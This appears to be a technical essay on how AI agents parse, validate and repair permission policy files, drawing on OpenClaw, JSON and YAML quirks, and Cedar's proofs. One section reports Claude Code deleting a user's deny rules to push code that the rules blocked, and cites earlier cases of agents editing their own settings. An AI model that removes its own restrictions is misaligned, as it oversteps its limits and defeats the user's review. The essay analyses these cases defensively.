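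Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one participant called Cursor's sandbox either completely impractical or beyond their understanding. Cursor replied with a short summary and asked for specific failures. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company introduced the sandbox partly to avoid making its allow lists more elaborate. Some of the difficulty had therefore moved from one kind of configuration to another.

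### A blocked user and two deleted rules

In the most striking case, described in *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (Bosch, 2026), the agent itself got round a refused action. Bosch had blocked Claude Code from pushing code to outside repositories, in order to review everything before it left the machine. Bosch had told Claude Code what to block and let it write the rules in the settings file.

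When two contributions were ready, Claude Code told Bosch to approve the push when prompted. No prompt appeared, because a deny rule blocks an action without prompting. Bosch asked how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now." Claude Code deleted the two deny rules, pushed to both repositories and then offered to restore the rules.

Bosch considers the message ambiguous, since all of it could be a request for instructions or the second half could be an order. Another reader might think it plainly offered full permission. Either way, the case fits the objection to strictness well. The deny rule was stricter than Bosch wanted, because it was meant to guarantee a review that an ask rule would have produced. When the rule got in the way, the quickest fix removed it completely.

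The agent also made it easier to drop a deny rule. Normally a person has to find the file, understand the format and edit it, which leaves time to reconsider. Here one irritated sentence was enough. Bosch cites two earlier reports, from November 2025 and January 2026, of Claude Code editing its own settings despite restrictions. Those reports came from deliberate tests of the permission system, whereas Bosch was just trying to submit some work.

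No parser could have helped, because the file was valid before and after the edit. The useful protection is to treat the policy file differently from the agent's other files. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, advises blocking agents from writing to configuration files, wherever those files are. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with a slightly less strict rule. Agents may edit the user's project folders freely, but a write anywhere else in the home directory always prompts the user, because it could change the agent's own permissions. Both rules are strict, but they should rarely annoy anyone, because people don't often need an agent to change its own policy.

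Systems can avoid this kind of standoff by giving the agent a way to continue after a refusal. OpenAI's reviewer gives the agent a reason for each rejection, and in more than half of cases the agent then finds an acceptable solution. Claude Code's auto mode works similarly, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. When there is no such option, users have to find their own way around the block. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

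### How OpenClaw refuses a file

Evidence about rejected policy files is much scarcer, and the open-source agent OpenClaw is the best-documented case. Its main program, the gateway, reads one configuration file that covers everything from chat accounts to the tools and plugins an agent may use. The file is in JSON5, a version of JSON that permits comments and trailing commas, so OpenClaw accepts two of the most common JSON mistakes. It is otherwise strict. CoClaw, an independent help site, lists unknown keys, wrong types and invalid values among the faults that stop the gateway from starting.

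According to OpenClaw's design note for this behaviour, only a few commands can run while the file is invalid, such as those that show logs, report status or diagnose the fault. Like the exemption that Kubernetes recommends for webhooks, this keeps the tools needed for the repair working.

A gateway that is already running handles an invalid edit differently. According to OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks*, it skips the edit, logs that it did so, and keeps its current configuration. That avoids an outage over a typo. But if an operator bans a plugin and makes a syntax error in the same edit, the gateway still allows the plugin, and the operator may believe the ban is in force. At the next restart, which could be weeks later, the gateway refuses to start, and whoever restarted it may not know why.

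Before OpenClaw saves its own changes to the file, it checks the new version and rejects it if it is invalid or much smaller than the old one. It keeps a copy of the rejected text. Restrictions are less likely to vanish unnoticed when a program's changes have to pass the same check as a person's.

### Upgrades that stop the gateway

Someone who makes a typo and sees an error a moment later can usually connect the two, but an error after an upgrade may appear when the operator has changed nothing. In one case that CoClaw says "catches a lot of people after upgrades," OpenClaw prints a message that it has migrated an old key, and the operator assumes the problem is solved. The gateway still refuses to start because the file on disk contains the old name.

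OpenClaw's documentation has been inconsistent about whether the gateway migrates old keys at startup. An earlier version of its repair page said that it did. *Config and migration repairs* now states that the gateway leaves the file unchanged at startup and prints a hint to run the repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`. The page on validation gives both accounts within a few paragraphs. An operator with a stopped gateway could reasonably follow the wrong one.

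Operators of older installations have more to do. OpenClaw supports migration only from formats that its releases have written since 1 July 2026. An operator whose file contains a retired key must first install a particular intermediate release, run the repair there, and then upgrade again. One retired key is a WhatsApp setting that OpenClaw had ignored since April 2026. Removing it doesn't change how the program behaves, but a file that contains it fails validation, so in that case strictness took up the operator's time without protecting anyone.

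OpenClaw has loosened its rules in places, perhaps for this reason. It warns about leftover settings for one removed plugin but otherwise ignores them, so that the gateway can start after an update. If it doesn't recognise a model provider's interface type, which may come from a newer release, it skips that provider instead of refusing to start. Both exceptions make sense for settings that add a feature, since the agent can run without that feature.

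### Whether the repair removes restrictions

The repair command is the easiest way to get past a refusal, so its effect on a faulty restriction matters more than the parser's. OpenClaw's command reference from early 2026 states that `doctor --fix` makes a backup, drops unknown keys and lists each one it removes. The design note and Kaxo's *openclaw doctor --fix*, a guide from outside the project, also describe the command as removing unknown keys.

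Suppose an operator tries to ban a plugin but types `denny` instead of `deny`. The strict parser rejects the file, so the gateway won't start. The operator runs the repair, which deletes the misspelled key, and the gateway starts with the plugin allowed. A lenient parser that ignored the key would also have allowed the plugin, but it would have left the typo in the active file, where someone might later have spotted it. After the repair, the attempted ban is recorded only in the list of removals and the backup.

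The current documentation describes a more careful command, at least for some faults.

| Fault | What the repair does now | Effect on restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| A key OpenClaw has retired | Leaves the file alone and names the release to upgrade through | None lost, but the gateway can't start yet |
| Two conflicting lists of allowed tools | Merges them only if nobody's access changes, and otherwise asks the operator to decide | None lost |
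| A removed plugin was the only entry in the allow list, and no other plugin is enabled | Turns plugins off, because an empty list would allow others to load | Tighter |
| An invalid window for the agent's scheduled activity | Deletes the window | Looser, because the agent may then run at any hour unless it inherits another window |
| A broken file that the repair replaces with the last good copy | Saves the broken version beside it | Any restriction added since the last good copy is lost until someone copies it back |

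The middle rows follow the rule that errors may only tighten a policy, but the last two rows don't. If an operator limits the agent to working between nine and five but makes a formatting mistake, the repaired policy lets the agent run at three in the morning.

OpenClaw's promise not to strip keys covers a list of retired keys. A misspelled key was never valid, so it isn't on that list, and the newer documentation doesn't clearly replace the old rule that the repair removes unknown keys. The repair may still delete a misspelled restriction, so an operator should compare the repaired file with the backup before starting the gateway.

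A safer repair command could delete an unknown key from a block that only adds features, but stop and ask when the key sits beside permissions, since it may have been meant as one. Redpanda similarly checks permit rules more strictly than forbid rules.

### Making a refusal easier to live with

Advocates of strict parsing maintain that it can be easy to use. LangSec's home page lists a talk by Meredith Patterson called *Cats and Dogs Living Together: LangSec is Also About Usability*, and parts of the approach should help the person writing the file. If a format has a written grammar, an editor can mark errors while the operator is typing. If the program checks the whole file before using it, the operator also gets the errors from one place. A format simple enough for a small parser should also be easier for a person to learn. Roth's site operators and the users of PodSecurityPolicy both had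 trouble with policies whose effects they couldn't work out.

A grammar doesn't write good error messages, though. "Invalid config" leaves the operator to search a long file, and someone who can't find the fault will start deleting things. Compare a message such as this one, for an imaginary agent:

```
policy.json, line 14: unknown key "denied" in "permissions".
Did you mean "deny"? No rules from this file are in force.
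```

The suggestion is the same guess a lenient parser would have made, but a person decides whether to accept it. The final sentence matters as much, because it shows the operator what state the agent is in. OpenClaw's design note calls for part of this, with the full path of each unknown key and a list of the migrations needed.

Test runs are the other standard response, and nearly all the older systems came to rely on them. CSP has a report-only mode, SELinux has a permissive mode, and Cerbos suggests running its strict mode in tests first. Android introduced SELinux enforcement in stages. Version 4.3 logged violations, 4.4 enforced the policy for a few core programs, and 5.0 enforced it throughout. A test run may never end, as happened on the Red Hat machines, so it needs a set date for enforcement to begin.

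A strict parser is easier to test than a strict permission rule. An operator can run the parser on a file in a moment, before anyone depends on the result, but has to wait until someone tries legitimate work to learn whether a rule blocks it. OpenClaw has a command for checking files, `openclaw config validate`. A team could run such a check on every proposed change to a shared policy, using each release that its members have installed, without stopping anyone's agent. The check must behave like the program that later reads the file, as CrowdStrike's outage showed.

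Warning periods help with upgrades. A vendor that renames a key can accept both names for some months and warn about the old one. If the key sets a restriction, this is safe only if the program keeps enforcing the old key during that time, because a program that warns but ignores the key leaves the restriction off. Operators also need to notice the warning, and experience with prompts shows that people stop paying attention when there are too many.

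### What prompts can say about parsers

There is good evidence that people check prompts less carefully as the number of prompts grows. That finding doesn't carry over directly to strict parsing, because a parser rarely rejects a file. Anthropic writes of developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Most people edit a policy file far less often, and a rejected file usually contains a real fault, whereas most prompts concern a harmless command. If rejections come once a month and are nearly always justified, operators are unlikely to get into the habit of bypassing them.

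A rejected file becomes a prompt only if the program offers a choice, as Claude Code does in its startup dialog about a broken settings file. The quickest option is to continue without the broken settings, and a developer in the middle of a task may choose it without thinking about which restrictions will be lost. If the session began with several other dialogs, the research on prompts applies fairly well. When a program simply stops, people have to do something deliberate to get around it.

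The evidence on rules and refused actions carries over better. People who were blocked repeatedly chose a broader remedy than they needed, such as allowing all of Python to run one script or giving up CSP because one part of it was hard. Someone whose agent won't start can do the same by deleting the whole deny block, or by running a repair command and accepting whatever it does. They will be most tempted after an upgrade, when they have changed nothing and want to get back to work.

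A strict parser is less likely to drive people away from managed policies than from personal or project files. A developer can easily delete a personal or project file, but usually can't change an administrator's file and has to ask for help. However, one faulty managed file may leave a whole company waiting for the administrator. Anthropic had a similar problem with Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. When the entire agent ran inside a virtual machine, any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside the machine, where it could still talk to the user and help find the fault. The code that the agent executed still ran inside, and the restrictions on files and network access stayed in force.

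Agents may increase the temptation to switch protections off. Bosch's case suggests that a second agent, if told to get a rejected policy to load, could delete the faulty line. That is often the shortest edit that works, and the agent would not know whether the line mattered unless someone had told it. Nobody appears to have studied this.

None of the figures here counts people who weakened a policy because a program refused to read it. A vendor could measure this fairly easily by comparing each file its program rejects with the next one it accepts, and recording whether any deny rules had disappeared.

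## Can every parser of a policy be made to agree?

The choice between rejecting a faulty policy file and repairing it would matter less if every program reading the file enforced the same rules. Engineers have tried to achieve this by narrowing the formats, parsing each file only once, specifying how to repair errors, and testing programs against each other. These remedies protect different parts of the process that turns a file's bytes into a decision, and some faults get past all of them.

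### What the JSON standard permits

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the current JSON standard, states that programs agree on the contents of an object if every name in it is unique. It describes the behaviour of software that receives an object with duplicate names as "unpredictable", and lists what parsers commonly do without choosing between the options.

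The JSON standard also requires programs that write JSON to follow the grammar exactly, but it allows parsers to accept forms that aren't JSON. An engine can therefore conform to the standard whether it accepts or rejects comments and trailing commas.

Parsers can also disagree about numbers. The standard lets programs limit the precision they support, and most use a format that can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion exactly. If a deny rule named an account by a 17-digit number, some engines could round the number and block a different account.

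Douglas Crockford, who was largely responsible for JSON's design, wanted a firmer rule on duplicate names. In *JSON Duplicate Keys*, Crockford (2013) told a JavaScript mailing list that unique names would be compulsory in a perfect world, "but we can't" make that change. He suggested that a parser should reject a duplicate and, if it didn't, must keep the last value. Under this rule, one parser might refuse a file that another loaded, but two parsers would never load different values from the same file. CouchDB's two parsers did load different values from the same input until Apache made both keep the last value. The 2017 standard doesn't include Crockford's rule.

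### Narrower JSON and stricter defaults

I-JSON (Internet JSON) closes several of these gaps. *The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) forbids duplicate names and certain malformed characters, and requires UTF-8 encoding. A protocol that uses I-JSON can require programs to reject any message that breaks these rules. The designers of an agent policy format could adopt both the rules and the rejection requirement in one sentence of their documentation.

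The rules have an effect only if the receiving program checks them. Bray points out in the blog post *I-JSON* (2015) that the specification defines a kind of message, not conformance for software. Bray adds that one class of attacks on security protocols goes away if the receiver does check.

I-JSON is lenient about unknown names, however, and recommends that programs ignore any they don't recognise. It accepts that some protocols have needed to reject unknown names, but calls that approach "overly restrictive and brittle" in general. The advice to ignore them suits messages in which a new field adds a feature. If policy engines followed it, though, they would all ignore a misspelled `"denied"` and so agree on a policy with no deny list.

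Go's standard library is an example of how slowly a stricter default spreads. Its original JSON package, which was behind the first MCP flaw, accepts duplicate names and ignores case when matching field names. In November 2026 the Go team called the case matching a surprising default and a potential security vulnerability, and cited the CouchDB flaw as a reason to reject duplicates. The new package, `encoding/json/v2`, rejects duplicates and invalid UTF-8, and it matches names exactly unless the developer chooses otherwise. It became stable in Go 1.27, released on 19 August (Go, 2026).

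Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* says that the old package "will never go away" and that nobody has to migrate. Since version 1.27 the old package has run on the new code, but according to the Go release notes it still behaves as before, apart from the wording of some errors. A policy engine that is rebuilt with the newest release and otherwise unchanged is therefore as lenient as it was. A proxy and a server both written in Go can also disagree because only one of them has moved to the new package. MCP's maintainers had already replaced the old package with another project's parser, which introduced the second flaw.

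Old code can also be less strict than its developer thinks. The original package has an option to reject unknown fields, but it has no effect in any part of the data that has its own parsing code. An engine might therefore catch a misspelled key in one block of a policy and ignore the same mistake in another.

| Irregularity | JSON standard | I-JSON | Go's new package, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
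| The same name twice | Advises against it, no fixed result | Forbids it | Error |
| `Deny` instead of `deny` | A different name | A different name | Treats it as unknown |
| Unknown name, such as `denied` | No rule | Advises ignoring it | Ignores it |
| Trailing comma | Parser may accept it | Forbids it | Error |
| Text where a list belongs | Valid | Valid | Error |

A developer can set Go's new package to reject unknown names too. It would then catch every fault in the table, but only in programs that use it.

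### YAML's two versions

The newer version of YAML removes many of the older one's surprises, but both remain in use. The changes go well beyond the treatment of `yes`, `no`, `on` and `off`.

| Line in a policy file | Under YAML 1.1 | Under YAML 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| `start: 22:30` | The number 1350, because 1.1 reads it in base 60 | The text "22:30" |
| `max_edits: 010` | 8 | 10 |
| `max_edits: 1_000` | The number 1,000 | The text "1_000" |
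| `<<: *shared_denials` | Copies in a block of rules defined elsewhere in the file | An ordinary key named `<<` |

The difference in the last row could do the most damage. An operator who keeps common deny rules in one block and merges them into several policies would lose all of those rules if a parser followed version 1.2 exactly and the engine ignored unknown keys.

YAML 1.2 dates from July 2009. According to ryl's *YAML version compatibility*, the checker ryl follows it, while yamllint, another checker, relies on a library that defaults to the 1.1 rules. According to the same page, the differences don't affect most YAML files. A team could therefore run both checkers for years before they disagreed.

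Kubernetes has taken an approach that needs no new parsers. *KEP-5295* (2025) proposed KYAML, a subset of YAML with less room for misreading. It was experimental in Kubernetes 1.34 and became stable in 1.37. According to *package kyaml*, KYAML always puts text values in double quotation marks, uses brackets and braces instead of indentation, and quotes keys that a parser might misread, such as `no`. Every KYAML file is also valid YAML, so existing tools can read it without changes (Kubernetes, 2026).

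In KYAML, the ambiguous line from earlier would read `network: "off"`, and parsers for either version of YAML would produce the text "off". The engine would still have to interpret that text. KYAML is also optional, and it constrains only the program that writes the file. Ordinary YAML parsers still accept the ambiguous form, so a person who edits the file by hand can reintroduce the ambiguity.

### Parsing a policy once

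An organisation can also arrange for only one parser to see the original file. The design has four steps:

1. A checker reads the file's bytes and parses them, rejecting the file if there is any error.
2. The checker compares the resulting syntax tree with the schema and with the organisation's own rules.
3. It writes the tree out as a new file in a fixed form.
4. The policy engine reads only the new file.

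If the original file had two limits under the same name and the checker's parser kept only one, the new file contains only that limit. The engine then enforces the policy the checker approved, which may not be the one the operator meant.

When the checker and the engine are parts of one program, the checker can hand over the tree itself, as LangSec recommends. Separate programs need the written form in step 3, and it helps if each tree has only one possible spelling. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such a form for digital signatures. It removes spaces between elements, sorts the names in each object, keeps lists in their original order, and fixes how to write every number and string. Take this small policy:

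```json
{ "max_edits": 5.0,
  "deny":  ["read:.env"],
  "allow": ["run:tests"] }
```

Its canonical form is one line:

```json
{"allow":["run:tests"],"deny":["read:.env"],"max_edits":5}
```

Before a program acts on signed data, it must confirm that the data is valid I-JSON, check it against the conventions of the system that uses it, and verify the signature. It must stop if any step fails. The document is informational and not on the standards track, so its influence depends on who adopts it.

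A signature over the canonical form can also reveal that two parsers disagree. Suppose a checker keeps the last of two duplicate values and signs the result, but the engine receives the original file and keeps the first. The engine's canonical form differs from the signed one, so verification fails. This works only if the engine enforces the same tree it verified. Apple's DER library lost that kind of protection because its later routines reread the raw bytes after validation.

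The larger weakness is that the organisation has to control what the engine reads. It can do so for a policy it deploys itself, but many agent products open a project's settings file directly from the repository. Cursor's editor and command-line agent use different permission files, so each would need its own arrangement. Claude Code picks up most edits to its settings during a session, so the checker would have to process every edit before Claude Code could read it.

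Rewriting a file can also delete restrictions. Many programs copy a parsed file into a fixed structure that holds only the fields they know, so they drop any others when they write the file out again. In the earlier example of 100 machines, 70 had a release that recognised `disableRemoteControl`. If an outdated checker rewrote the policy and dropped that key, the restriction would be missing on all 100 machines instead of 30. The checker should therefore reject unknown keys, even if the engines behind it ignore them.

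The code that writes a policy file can change the policy in less obvious ways. When a Go program writes out a list that was never set, the old JSON package produces `null` and the new one produces an empty list. In a managed Claude Code file, `null` removes a key, but an empty list blocks everything for several of the administrator's allow lists. Switching a working tool to the new package could therefore lock developers out.

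Cedar's developers printed random policies and parsed the output to check that they got the same policies back. Disselkoen and colleagues found eight bugs this way. In one, the printing code sometimes left out the parentheses around a negation, and parentheses in a rule's condition can decide who gets access.

Parsing once also has drawbacks for the operator. The canonical file is a single line with no comments, so it loses any note explaining why a deny rule exists. If the engine later reports a fault, the position it gives refers to a file the operator didn't write.

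### Repairing errors the same way everywhere

The HTML5 standard made browsers repair broken pages the same way by specifying the repairs. Agent vendors could do the same for policy files, but repairing a policy also determines what the agent may do. The table illustrates this difficulty with duplicate names, comparing a rule that keeps the last value with one that keeps the stricter one.

| Duplicated setting | Keep the last value | Keep the tighter result |
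|---|---|---|
| `max_edits` is 5, then 50 | 50 | 5 |
| `deny` lists A, then B | B | A and B |
| `allow` lists A and B, then B and C | B and C | B |
| Session records kept for 30 days, then 90 | 90 | Neither is clearly tighter |

Any parser can keep a field's last value, whatever the field means, so this rule makes engines agree, but it can loosen a policy. Keeping the tighter result is safer, but a parser must be programmed to treat `max_edits` as a limit and `allow` as a list of permissions. An old release can't apply that rule to a field added later, so engines disagree again whenever two machines run different releases.

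A compromise is to use the stricter result for fields the engine recognizes and to reject the file if an unrecognized name appears twice. This would seldom stop anyone's work, since nobody has a good reason to write the same name twice.

YAML's history suggests that specifying repairs wouldn't be enough to make every parser agree. Version 1.2 clearly defined `off` as text, but software that follows the older rule is still in use 17 years later. Claude Code changed its repairs for sandbox settings between two consecutive releases. A policy file could include its format version, and an engine could then apply that version's repairs or refuse the file if it didn't support them. Old engines would need to recognise the version field, so the designers would have to include it from the first release.

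### Testing programs against a proved model

Even if all engines build the same tree from a file, they can apply its rules differently. The Cedar team at Amazon addressed this by writing most of the engine twice, once as production code in Rust and once as a model in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Disselkoen and colleagues needed 1,673 lines of Lean and 11,579 lines of Rust for the components that evaluate requests and validate policies.

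The team wrote another 5,714 lines of proofs about the model. They proved that a matching forbid rule always wins, that the order of rules never matters, and that every function in the model finishes. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs in the validator, one of which would have made it run forever on certain inputs.

The proofs apply to the model, not to the Rust code that customers run. To check that the two agree, the team runs both on randomly generated policies, data and requests and compares the answers. If these inputs were generated independently, they would rarely fit together and most tests would end in an early error. The generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that refer to that data. In 2024 each test ran for six hours a day. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that by 2026 the team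 was running about 100 million comparisons a night. Slides by luxas.dev state that the project doesn't release a version that fails.

Disselkoen and colleagues list the bugs that random testing had found by 2024:

| What the test checks | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| The Rust code and the model reach the same decision | 6 |
| The Rust code and the model accept the same policies as valid | 4 |
| A policy stays the same after printing and parsing | 6 |
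| A policy stays the same after printing, formatting and parsing | 2 |
| A validated policy never raises a type error | 3 |
| The parser survives random bytes | 0 |

Ten of the 21 bugs were disagreements between two programs that one team had written for the same language. One was a mistake in the model, which rejected a valid form of network address. In another, the two programs measured the length of text differently, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it confused users. In a third, an outside Rust package accepted octal (base 8) numbers in network addresses and the model didn't, which is similar to YAML's `010` problem. The team later replaced the package with its own parser. If one team working from one specification produced ten such disagreements, separate companies working from public documentation should expect more.

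Random testing had also missed nine bugs, three of which involved malformed input. The parser crashed on some malformed policies and accepted others that it should have rejected, and the schema parser accepted unknown attributes. The generators build a syntax tree and then print it, so they produce only well-formed policies. The team also fed the parser random bytes, but these seldom resemble a policy closely enough to reach the faulty code. In 2024 the researchers were looking into a method that starts from the grammar and varies it.

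Cedar's parser also has no Lean model. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that Lean lacked a library for generating parsers and that it was unclear what they could prove about a model of one. LangSec researchers would have an answer to the second problem, since they have already defined what makes a parser correct. For now, Cedar's proofs begin after parsing, so they don't address the dispute over strict and lenient parsing.

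Cedar also has a separate implementation in Go, which the proofs don't cover. The team saves a small selection of the randomly generated cases with each version and uses them as integration tests. Each case records inputs and the expected result, so a program in another language can run it without Lean. The saved cases show whether the Go and Rust versions give the same answers on those inputs. They are a weaker check than the nightly runs because they are fixed. The testing tool also chose them to exercise different parts of the Rust code, so they could miss a mistake in Go code that has no Rust equivalent.

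A team with no formal model can still compare two parsers on real data. Go's migration guide recommends jsonsplit, a tool that runs the old and new JSON packages on the same input, logs any difference and returns the old package's result. This roughly doubles the work of parsing, so the tool can check only a random sample. For a policy engine, logging a difference isn't enough, because the agent would carry on under one of two conflicting readings. It would be safer to copy Apple's phones, which stop the app when their parsers disagree.

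Cedar can also compare two policies, which would help after a repair or an upgrade. *Cedar* describes a tool that translates two sets of rules into logical formulas and searches for a request that one allows and the other refuses. If such a request exists, the tool shows an example. If not, the two sets treat every possible request the same way. Such checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average. After running a repair command, an operator could use the tool to look for any request that the repaired policy allows but the old one refused. The old file would have to parse, though, and the result assumes Cedar's treatment of errors, so it wouldn't carry over to a product such as Redpanda's that denies on error.

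### What agent policy files share

Agent products share some formats, but these leave decisions to each product. Several agents follow the Agent Skills specification, but its `allowed-tools` field is experimental, and the developer guide lets a program choose either skill when two have the same name. Claude Code's published schema describes only Claude Code's files. Several agent products evaluate Cedar rules, but some change how Cedar handles errors or requests that no rule matches. Under any of these arrangements, two products can accept the same file and give an agent different permissions.

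A conformance test that any vendor's policy engine could run would therefore have to test decisions as well as parsing. Each case would need the exact bytes of a policy file, the version it was written for, the folder where the session starts, an action and the acceptable outcomes. Teleport's benchmark has part of this structure, but it uses a different policy for each engine, so it doesn't test whether two engines read the same file the same way.

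| Test case | Action to try | What the case would check |
|---|---|---|
| `"deny": "read:.env"`, without brackets | Read `.env` | Repair of a wrong type |
| `"denied"` instead of `"deny"` | Read `.env` | Unknown keys beside permissions |
| `max_edits` of 5, then 50 | Make a sixth edit | Duplicate names |
| A deny rule that tests a missing field | Publish an unreviewed page | Errors during evaluation |
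| A ban on `./.env`, after the session moves to another folder | Read the first folder's `.env` | The starting point of paths |

Vendors might never agree on one correct way to handle the faulty files. OpenClaw would refuse to start on the first one, while Claude Code starts and suspends the allow rules. The test could accept any engine that rejects the policy file with an error or refuses to read `.env`, and fail only an engine that reads `.env`. Strict and lenient products could then both pass, as two parsers could under Crockford's rule. An engine that asks a person before reading `.env` would be harder to judge, because the operator wrote a ban.
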